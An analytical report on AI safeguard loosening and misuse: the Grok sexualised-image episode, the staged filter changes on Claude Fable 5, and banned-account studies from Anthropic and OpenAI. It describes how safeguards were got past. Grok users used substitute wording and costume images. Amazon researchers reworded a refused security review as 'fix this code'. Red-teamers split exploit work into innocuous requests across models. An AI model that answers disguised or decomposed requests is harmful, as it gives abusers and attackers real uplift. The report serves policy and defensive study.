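The two figures measure different things, so they aren't evidence that abuse fell from over half of images to 3%. Bouchaud counted any image of someone in minimal attire, while Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image and got one. Fontana and colleagues had no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether the rate went up or down. AI Forensics provides better evidence of a decline, because it compared similar figures two weeks apart and found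 a drop.

The later study better shows who was still obtaining sexualised images. Of the 19,998 people who requested images, 839 got at least one that was confirmed as sexualised.

| Users with confirmed cases | Number of users | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| One case | 669 | 43.8% |
| Two or more cases | 170 | 56.2% |
| The nine most active (included in the row above) | 9 | 20.3% |

Repeat users probably accounted for even more of the abuse than this suggests. The researchers saw only a sample of conversations, so some people with one recorded case will have had others. Suspending a few very active accounts could therefore have prevented much of the abuse, at least until their owners opened new ones.

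These users were persistent, but there is little sign that they were highly skilled. The most common requests were to make clothes more revealing (60% of cases), put someone in a sexualised outfit (54%) or remove clothing (42%). Three quarters of the cases combined at least two kinds of change. Some users supplied a picture of a costume and asked Grok to put it on the target, which might get past a filter that looks only for suspicious words. Another researcher's audit of 43 incidents, cited by Fontana and colleagues, found people using substitute terms to evade safeguards. Anyone could copy such terms from another user's public post.

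The data include only conversations in which Grok produced an image, so they can't show how many blunt requests it refused or how much disguising a request helped. Skill at prompting mattered a great deal if Grok refused, for example, 95% of blunt requests and 20% of disguised ones, but hardly at all if it refused about the same share of both.

### What regulators did

Within days, Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and several countries temporarily banned Grok. Formal findings have taken much longer. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its case on 12 January. In October it was still gathering evidence and had made no provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

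The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its network. Vergnolle notes that X's three annual risk reports didn't assess Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a low risk. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December 2026.

The European Union also passed a new law. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) says it covers AI systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, and systems that companies sell without reasonable measures to prevent this. The second part matters more for a general chatbot such as Grok, which isn't designed for this purpose. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) says the ban starts on 2 December 2026, so there is no evidence yet of its effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe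 needed another rule when it had barely enforced the ones it already had.

Victims needed help much sooner than this. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, a week after the first restrictions. Even after a post was removed, the image could remain available at its direct address.

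### Does the same apply to text, hacking and biology?

The Grok case is strong evidence that unskilled people can be the main beneficiaries when a service has few restrictions. It fits the idea of a ladder to harm, in which AI helps novices most if it supplies everything they lack. Grok did that, since the finished image was itself the harm and the service also published it. A threatening message or a basic scam email is likewise ready to use as soon as the model writes it, so loosening the rules on such content could also attract many people who would never have looked for a specialist tool.

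Serious hacking and building biological weapons take many more steps than sexualising a photo, and many of those steps happen outside the chat, so one good answer rarely gives a novice everything they need. Presumably, very few people want to build a biological weapon compared with the number who would sexualise a photo for fun, so a similar loosening of the rules wouldn't produce millions of attempts.

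Grok is also a poor test of whether skilled attackers benefit from disguising their requests. It restricted so little in the first weeks that a blunt request worked as well as a disguised one. Companies that loosen cyber or biology filters usually move from strict to somewhat less strict, where skill at prompting helps most.

The speed at which demand can change probably does carry over to other cases. Grok's output rose fourteenfold in little more than a week, and no one could have predicted from its earlier traffic what people were about to ask for. A company that loosens a cyber filter after studying last month's blocked requests could also misjudge what users will ask for, though on a smaller scale, particularly if users tell each other what now works.

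## What happened when the filters on Claude Fable 5 were tightened and then loosened?

Grok started with almost no restrictions and gained some after a scandal, whereas Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 mostly became less restricted in 2026. Anthropic launched it with unusually strict filters, tightened them further for some coding tasks, and then loosened them in three stages. It published figures for each stage, so this is probably the best-documented case of a company loosening its filters. It is fairly clear which tasks became easier, and therefore which professions benefited, but how much attackers benefited is mostly guesswork.

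| Date in 2026 | What changed | Effect on users, by Anthropic's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with broad filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls | Everyone loses access |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cyber classifier | More false positives in routine coding |
| 7 August | A new biology classifier replaces the old one | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
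| 1 September | Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per coding session |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 replaces Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks |

### A cautious launch

Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75* explains that Anthropic had judged an earlier Mythos model too good at finding vulnerabilities to release to the public. To offer this level of ability to everyone, Anthropic added classifiers that passed most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

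On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It no longer thought this was enough, partly because it worried about well-resourced groups and partly because the models had become good at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

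Anthropic stressed that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, but a few professions could still have fallbacks in most of their sessions. Suppose security professionals and biologists account for 3% of sessions. If the filters trigger a fallback in 90% of their sessions and 2% of everyone else's, the overall rate is about 4.6%.

Complaints from the first few days suggest that Fable 5's filters blocked some legitimate security work. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, wrote that the model rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes her and also cites the security researcher Matt Suiche, who said that a request to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the filter. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff,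 told CSO that his routine incident response and forensic work went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists secure coding and incident response among the benign uses it doesn't intend to block.

These are anecdotes, but independent testers had the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

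Opus 4.8 still answered blocked requests, so these users lost only the difference in quality between the two models' answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 45.7%. Anthropic says Fable 5's lead grows with the length and complexity of the task. So a patient asking about a blood test probably lost very little, while a security engineer working through a long investigation may have lost a lot. When the filter loosens, users likewise gain only the improvement over Opus 4.8's answer.

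Anthropic also apologised in launch week for safeguards that had worked without notifying users. In the apology, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company promised to make the safeguards visible. It warned that this would make them easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while. Notices help honest users understand why an answer is worse than expected, but attackers can also use them to learn which wordings fail.

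### The Amazon report

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

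The bypass was simple. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026) quotes the security researcher Katie Moussouris, who explains that the Amazon team used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues". The researchers then asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

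Moussouris objected that this wasn't a bypass. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and write a test to confirm the fix, and she argued that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing code.

Anthropic argued in its defence that the researchers had obtained nothing special. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. By the marginal-risk test, the reported answers therefore gave attackers almost no additional help.

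This is good evidence about those particular answers but weaker evidence about the technique. The flaws were already public or planted by the researchers, so it isn't surprising that weaker models could find them. The government's more serious worry would have been that asking Fable 5 to "fix this code" might also lead it to repair, and so reveal, a flaw no other model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but a test on easy flaws can't rule out that it would do so on harder ones.

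The case also shows that disguising a request can take little prompting skill. "Fix this code" is what an ordinary programmer would type. Turning the repairs into working scripts was harder and took some knowledge of security. A skilled hacker with no expertise in jailbreaking could have stumbled on the method.

### Stricter filters in July

On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, US government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The company acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

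Attackers probably lost very little from this change. The new classifier passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic had just shown could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped the request, the attacker got much the same answer as before. The new classifier may still have been worthwhile as a precaution against harder flaws, and it helped get the model back online for everyone.

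The tighter filters mostly hurt ordinary programmers. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that many users were convinced Fable 5 had come back less capable. An outside benchmarking group found that the model hadn't changed, but that a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### Biology in August

The August update was the first real loosening. Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, describing the harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. After retraining the classifier, Anthropic checked that it still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research.

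The 85% fall in fallbacks suggests that the launch filter was extremely broad. Under Anthropic's revised rules, most of the biology requests it had diverted were safe for Fable 5 to answer. Anthropic had expected this, and says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months until it had a more precise filter.

Patients and students gained most clearly. Clinicians also gained, since Fable 5 could now help with more of their work. Research biologists gained almost nothing, because their dual-use requests still went to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If patients, students and clinicians had caused 85 of every 100 fallbacks to the weaker model and researchers the other 15, an 85% reduction could have left researchers with as many fallbacks as before.

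The researchers did get a better substitute. Biology requests went to Opus 4.8 at launch, but by August they went to the newer Opus 5, which Anthropic considered less dangerous than Fable 5 in biology. For some blocked users, this change may have mattered as much as a loosening, though it wasn't strictly one.

Attackers probably got much less than their share of the newly allowed requests, because the topics they would care about most were still blocked. The most likely exception is an attacker who presents a dangerous question as a clinical or classroom one. Anthropic didn't publish how often such questions got past the new classifier.

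Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards on Fable 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) for that model judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. If that is right, removing the remaining filters would help moderately skilled offenders more than one might expect, although experts could still save time.

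### Finding flaws in September

Anthropic loosened the cyber filters in Fable 5.1, this time by changing the rules as well as the classifier. Anyone could now ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, as they already could with Opus 5, but requests to look for them in compiled programs were still blocked. Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1* cites Anthropic's headline figure of about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

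The four categories into which Anthropic sorts cyber requests help to show who gained from the new version.

| Category | Examples | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis, incident response | Allowed in principle, but often blocked by mistake | Far fewer mistaken blocks |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Partly blocked as a precaution | Finding flaws in source code allowed |
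| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Blocked | Mostly still blocked |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, hiding from security software | Blocked | Blocked |

People who maintain code benefited most. They could now ask for a security review directly, and the filter interrupted their other work less often. Penetration testers gained very little from the rule change, because breaking into systems and writing exploits stayed blocked even when the client had agreed. They had to apply for one of Anthropic's verification programmes or use a weaker model.

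Access to source code is a sensible rough sign of ownership for a bank's private software. It is a much weaker sign for open-source software, whose code anyone can download and which runs on a huge number of computers. The Amazon researchers had used open-source code. In June, Fable 5 refused the request to review code for security issues, which Fable 5.1 would accept from anybody in September.

Still, attackers may have gained little at the time, because they could already get similar help from Opus 5. Anthropic tested Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, without safeguards on 228 open-source projects. Mythos 5.1 identified a vulnerability in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. Mythos 5.1 was much better at exploiting flaws. In a separate test on Firefox, it wrote a full working exploit in 98% of trials, compared with 52% for Opus 5. Anthropic had therefore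 allowed users to find vulnerabilities, which the new model did no better than the old one, while still blocking them from writing exploits, which it did much better.

The weakness of this argument is that Anthropic itself had chosen to let Opus 5 search source code. By September, that permissive model was already on the market, but Anthropic could have restricted it. Critics of marginal risk warn about this slippery slope.

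An expert attacker would gain more from this permission than a novice. An attacker with a list of flaws still needs an exploit, which Fable 5.1 won't write. An expert can write one by hand, but a novice would have to find another tool.

Tests by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack the safeguards, suggest how an expert might go further. Its testers spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws and never got a complete one from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, they split the work into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, but only after a second, weaker model supplied the crucial steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well by themselves, though this is a prediction, not a test result. If the prediction is wrong, Fable 5.1's answers to the harmless-looking requests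 helped people who knew how to combine them.

### How much of the 60% was better detection?

Part of the 60% reduction came from permitting a category of request, which doesn't require a classifier to get better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Suppose a set of coding sessions used to produce 100 interventions: 40 for finding flaws in source code, 30 for harmless programming, and 30 for penetration testing and exploits. If the new version allows all 40 of the requests to find flaws and 20 of the harmless programming requests, interventions fall by 60%. But better detection accounts for only a third of that fall, and penetration testers trigger as many interventions as before.

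The true proportions could be quite different. Anthropic tested the two changes separately, using samples of real traffic that an AI model had sorted into defensive and risky requests. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer searches of source code than Fable 5 and significantly fewer defensive coding tasks. So detection improved, at least by the AI grader's standards, but these tests don't show how much each change contributed to the 60%.

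The distinction matters because once Anthropic allows searches of source code, attackers can run them too, and the company's statistics no longer count letting those searches through as a classifier error. Anthropic's test of harmful requests covers the prohibited and high-risk categories, and Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged virtually every example in it. That result is reassuring about malware and exploits, but it can't show whether attackers benefited from the newly permitted searches, which aren't in the test.

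Many false positives remained. Fable 5.1's filters still triggered more often than those on Opus 5, because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model. On Terminal-Bench, a test of tasks that programmers do by typing commands, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. As paddo points out, the two are the same model, and the difference came from cyber safeguards interrupting tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

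### Fable 5.2

Anthropic loosened the filters a third time with Fable 5.2 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing across Anthropic's chat, coding and office products. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

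If nearly all of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity or biology, these percentages imply that about three quarters concerned cybersecurity. Cybersecurity requests would then make up about four fifths of the blocks that disappeared. These fractions are rough estimates because the percentages are rounded, but programmers and IT staff probably gained more from this version than patients or students did.

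The same professions missed out as before. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research. Blocked cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, the same fallback as in June, while blocked biology requests go to Opus 5.

But the model behind the filter had improved considerably. Asked to rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 without safeguards. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reported that the new version did roughly twice as well as its predecessor at finding flaws.

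This weakens the earlier case for allowing everyone to search source code. In September, an attacker could have found about as much with Opus 5. If Fable 5.2 still allows these searches, it may find some vulnerabilities that no other public model can, and Anthropic said in July that it wanted to block that kind of finding. Maintainers also gain, because they can fix the flaws they learn about. Who gains more will depend on whether maintainers search first and how quickly they install the fixes.

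### What attackers gained

Anthropic has published partial figures on the harmless requests that each change let through but very little on the malicious ones, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the newly allowed requests came from attackers. It doesn't break down the beneficiaries by type of user, so the gains for patients, clinicians and maintainers are inferences from the subjects it unblocked. It published a report on misuse in September 2026 but hasn't published rates of misuse for Fable 5 before and after any of these changes.

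The closest substitute is a test in which an AI model plays the attacker. It gets 400 attempts at a task such as stealing data, learns when the filter blocks it, and can go back and try another approach. Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker about as well as Fable 5 had. paddo adds that every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests came from the fallback model. This suggests the filter changes didn't make serious attacks much easier. However, an automated attacker may be a poor guide to what a patient human expert would do, especially one who splits the task between several services.

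The headline percentages also measure different things. The launch figure is the share of sessions with any fallback, the August one is a change in the number of biology fallbacks, and the September one is interventions per coding session. Nobody has measured how far cyber blocks have fallen since the summer, and multiplying the reductions together to get 84% would not show it. A few heavy users could account for much of the drop in interventions.

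All of these percentages come from Anthropic, which sells the model. Outsiders have supplied complaints, benchmark results and some attempts to break the safeguards, but Anthropic commissioned many of those attempts and reported the results itself. Since June, Anthropic has kept all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, so it already has the data to check the accounts behind newly allowed requests. It keeps the traffic for safety purposes, including catching attacks spread over many requests and reducing false positives.

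### The November pause

On 30 November, three weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had stopped the general release of new frontier models. Amodei (2026) argues that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), he says the company found its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

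This doesn't contradict the claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards were as robust as the previous version's. A classifier that misses one dangerous request in a thousand may be good enough for one model but not for the next, because a more capable model gives the attacker more help with each miss. To keep the risk constant, Anthropic would have to make its filters more accurate with every release, or widen the safety margin again and take back some of what programmers and patients had gained since the summer.

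## Who gets caught misusing AI services, and how skilled are they?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on people they have banned for misuse. These people range from suspected Russian spies to someone in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news. In Anthropic's largest study, attackers' technical skill was only weakly related to how dangerous their use of AI was, which is some evidence against the idea that skilled attackers gain most. But the companies can only report on people they catch, and skilled attackers are probably harder to catch.

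### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found these accounts. The study left out other accounts banned in the same period because they lacked enough detail to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques hackers use. The researchers matched 13,873 observed actions to 482 techniques in the catalogue.

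| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, nearly always malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare an attack, and few used it to find their way around a network they had already broken into.

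Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up three parts: the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed to the harm they wanted, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such factors, because an attack that lacks one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues added them so that the score would still flag a worrying case when one part was absent or unclear. In their example, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding tool accidentally produces an attack that can spread by itself. Multiplying would give a score of zero because the user meant no harm, while adding still counts how much the model helped. The drawback is that a high score doesn't mean an attack succeeded or was likely to succeed.

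The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Among the requests, developing capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while looking up the user accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%. Guru and colleagues saw more specialists building attack tools in the second half, but also more people of low or middling skill using Claude during live attacks.

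### How much did skill matter?

The threat part of the score includes the user's technical skill. To see whether skilled attackers were more dangerous in other ways, Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score and compared skill with the remainder. The correlation was 0.28, which means differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques an account used was an equally weak predictor. Whether people used the chat service, the coding tool or a direct connection to the model made no measurable difference.

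The best single marker of a dangerous account was using Claude to move through a victim's network. The 54 accounts that did this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. This difference may partly reflect the scoring method, which gives such techniques some of the highest weights.

At face value, a correlation of 0.28 means that skilled attackers have a slight advantage, though many unskilled offenders do just as well. The correlation would probably be well above 0.28 if skilled attackers got far more out of Claude than everyone else, and negative if novices did.

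However, the score doesn't measure uplift. If an expert and a novice each get Claude to write the same malware, Claude has contributed equally to both, even though the expert could have written it by hand. Skilled attackers could therefore have somewhat higher scores even if novices gained much more.

Skill is also hard to judge from someone's use of AI, because a novice can look like an expert when the model does the expert work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) acknowledges that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. If investigators misjudged the skill of many of the 832 users, the true relationship between skill and risk is probably stronger than 0.28.

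GTG-1002, the largely AI-run espionage campaign from 2025, received the highest score, 100. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. It stood out because its operators had built software around Claude that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. Building that software took skill, though a different kind from breaking into computers or writing jailbreaks.

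### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

That advantage may not have lasted. Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, says anyone can now download similar attack software. It claims that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", because AI does work that used to take a team of specialists.

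One of its clearest examples is a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, apparently alone and using stolen access to Claude. This person got into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations and built a search engine for exposing people linked to a political movement. But it is unclear how skilled they were beforehand. They had built their own scanning tool, and they used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. A good programmer might have managed much of this without Claude, but far more slowly. The case is therefore stronger evidence that one person can now do a team's work than that novices can now carry out expert attacks.

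Anthropic says suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, often didn't understand the systems they had entered and left the model to work out where the valuable data was. By contrast, a Chinese-speaking espionage group included two undergraduates who were studying computing, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The group's automated research produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month.

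The suspected Russian espionage case shows what AI can do for people who are already highly skilled. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian state hacking group. Such groups have always rewritten their malware after security companies learned to recognise it. This one had AI agents check whether security products detected its tools and rework the tools until they went undetected. Its operators presumably knew how to do this themselves, so their main gain was speed. Detecting malware protects people for much less time if the attacker can replace it almost immediately.

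None of the cyber operations in the report relied on an entirely new technique. People still chose the targets, and in several of the most serious break-ins, a human directed every step. AI seems to have reduced the work that familiar attacks require, which helps anyone short of time or staff. Spies can run more operations at once, and a lone activist can attempt attacks that used to need several people.

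### Experts who lack one skill

Outside cybersecurity, many of the people Anthropic caught were experts in one field who needed help with another.

| Who they were | What they already had | What Claude supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Rocket hardware and experience with it | Guidance software |
| A suspected contractor for Chinese state security | Messages from over 100 chat groups and a plan to recruit informants in Syria | Fluent Syrian Arabic |
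| A consultant in Mali | A state intelligence service as a client | The engineering for a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards |
| Staff and contractors for Russian state media | Established channels and audiences | Faster writing and translation |

It is hard to say whether these people count as skilled attackers. The Yemeni group knew about rockets but used Claude in place of software engineers, so the skill they lacked had little to do with weapons. Claude's help with software wasn't enough by itself, as their one known test flight appears to have failed. They went back to Claude within hours to find out why.

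Much of this help looks like ordinary translation or programming, which companies rarely want to block. Two Iranian surveillance units asked Claude to profile people and build software. Claude refused the explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but fulfilled many of those for surveillance tools. Loosening the rules on sensitive topics would give such users little if they mostly need ordinary coding help.

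The biology chapter is more relevant to loosening restrictions, because filters clearly affected what some users could get. It describes five cases involving working scientists, whom Anthropic doesn't accuse of intending harm. In one, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. The researchers had reached Claude through an unauthorised platform. Its developers then set the platform to send sensitive questions to another company's more permissive model.

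In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models limited this work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic judges that they gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis, much less than a stronger model could have given. If that is right, loosening the filters on its best models could have helped this expert substantially. The chikungunya researchers would have gained less if the rival model was nearly as good as Claude.

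The other three cases involved a family of viruses that includes smallpox, and venoms and toxins. The filters let most of this work through. Claude Opus 5 drafted a full grant application, including the experimental design, in about an hour. Anthropic had built its filter to stop novices from making known biological weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons. Experts in this field already had considerable freedom before any restrictions were loosened.

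Even among users who attract suspicion, most do not seem to be doing dangerous work. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

People without an audience gained little from using AI for propaganda. The operator in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 longer stories, and Anthropic found no sign that they spread beyond a few channels. Russian state media reached real audiences with Claude's help because they already had broadcasters and websites. In the Grok case, by contrast, the service itself both made the harmful image and published it where the victim could see it.

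A Chinese app studio ran a scam across more than 20 dating apps, using Claude to play over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks these characters talked to at least 25,000 real users, most of whom presumably didn't know they weren't real. In the text Claude received, each conversation looked like harmless role-play, because nothing in it showed that the studio was charging users to talk to someone who didn't exist. A filter that judges one conversation at a time would have been unlikely to block it, whether the rules were strict or loose.

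### What OpenAI has found

*Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, October 2025) reports that the people OpenAI banned had mostly used ChatGPT within their existing routines to work faster and make fewer mistakes. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given hackers new capabilities, and says the models consistently refused openly malicious requests.

Attackers could still get useful help by making requests that were less obviously malicious. A Russian-speaking malware developer asked for separate pieces of code that also had legitimate uses, then probably assembled them elsewhere. Some of the requests required deep knowledge of Windows, while others were routine tasks such as generating passwords in bulk. OpenAI judged a Chinese-language group that wrote phishing emails and malware to be technically competent but unsophisticated. The group discussed detailed aspects of encrypting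 its traffic but used a single fixed key.

OpenAI describes much of this activity as a grey zone of tasks such as translating texts, modifying code and building websites. The service already fulfils these requests, so many offenders don't need looser rules.

In the same report, OpenAI makes a rare comparison of harmful and protective use. It estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. This is encouraging, but the estimate doesn't measure how much money scammers gain or other users save. One scammer can send the same message to thousands of people, while someone who checks a suspicious text usually protects only themselves.

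OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The wider effort apparently had at least hundreds of staff and its own Chinese AI models, so the group might have gained little if ChatGPT had agreed.

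The February report also describes people with few skills. One member of a group that seemed to be trying to recruit American officials claimed to be a novice programmer and asked for simple instructions to install face-swapping software. ChatGPT provided them from the software's public documentation. A dating scam in Cambodia was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. As with propaganda, AI supplied only part of what the scammers needed, and OpenAI thinks targeted advertising was important to the scam's reach.

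OpenAI's later reports on propaganda are similar. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns whose posts mostly got little or no response. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate fake institute that also seems to have reached few people. In October, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed another fake research organisation, in Latin America. Local employees had written much of its published research, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

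Differences in timing, products and criteria may explain why OpenAI's finding that hackers gained no novel capabilities seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim about sophisticated attacks. Almost a year separates the two reports, and the models improved a great deal in that time. About 80% of the 832 accounts had misused Claude Code, which can run commands itself, whereas the malware developer whom OpenAI banned used ChatGPT to write code and ran it elsewhere. OpenAI looked for abilities that attackers couldn't have found elsewhere, while Anthropic looked at the speed, scale and depth of their operations. Both found mostly familiar techniques. AI probably saved attackers some work in 2025 and a lot more in 2026, without yet giving them entirely new kinds of attack.

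### The attackers who don't appear

All these reports are limited to the misuse that companies notice. In its biology chapter, Anthropic says that openly stating a harmful aim often suggests a lack of sophistication, since more capable people can make their requests look beneficial. If so, unskilled offenders will be easier to find.

Data on users who get caught can hide even a large advantage for skilled attackers. In a hypothetical example, a service has 1,000 malicious users, 100 of them skilled. The model gives serious help to 60% of the skilled users and 20% of the rest. The company catches 30% of its malicious users in general, but only 5% of the skilled ones who got serious help, because they disguised their activity.

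| | Skilled attackers | Unskilled offenders |
|---|---|---|
| All malicious users | 100 | 900 |
| Got serious help | 60 (60%) | 180 (20%) |
| Caught | 15 | 270 |
| Caught after getting serious help | 3 (20% of those caught) | 54 (20% of those caught) |

Skilled attackers were three times as likely as other attackers to get serious help, but there is no such difference among the banned accounts. A weak correlation like the one in the study of 832 accounts could arise in the same way.

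The bias could also run in the other direction, because investigators have good reason to look hardest for state-backed groups and outsiders help find them. For example, a tip from researchers who track the Russian mercenary company Wagner led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A petty criminal who asks for one scam email is much less likely to attract such attention.

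The choice of accounts also distorts the results. Guru and colleagues needed enough detail to identify specific techniques, which probably excluded many people who asked only a few questions. Those people could include complete novices who soon gave up and experts who needed a single answer to finish an attack. The study also treats each account as one attacker, but some people have many accounts, like the Bangladeshi operator with 29, so it may count the most persistent offenders several times.

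Better detection could explain some or all of the rise in medium and higher scores from 33% to 56%. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk offenders use a service throughout the year. At first the company catches 10% of each group, so 50 of the 150 banned accounts, or 33%, are higher-risk. It then improves its detection of higher-risk offenders and catches 25% of them. Now 125 of the 225 banned accounts, or 56%, are higher-risk, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

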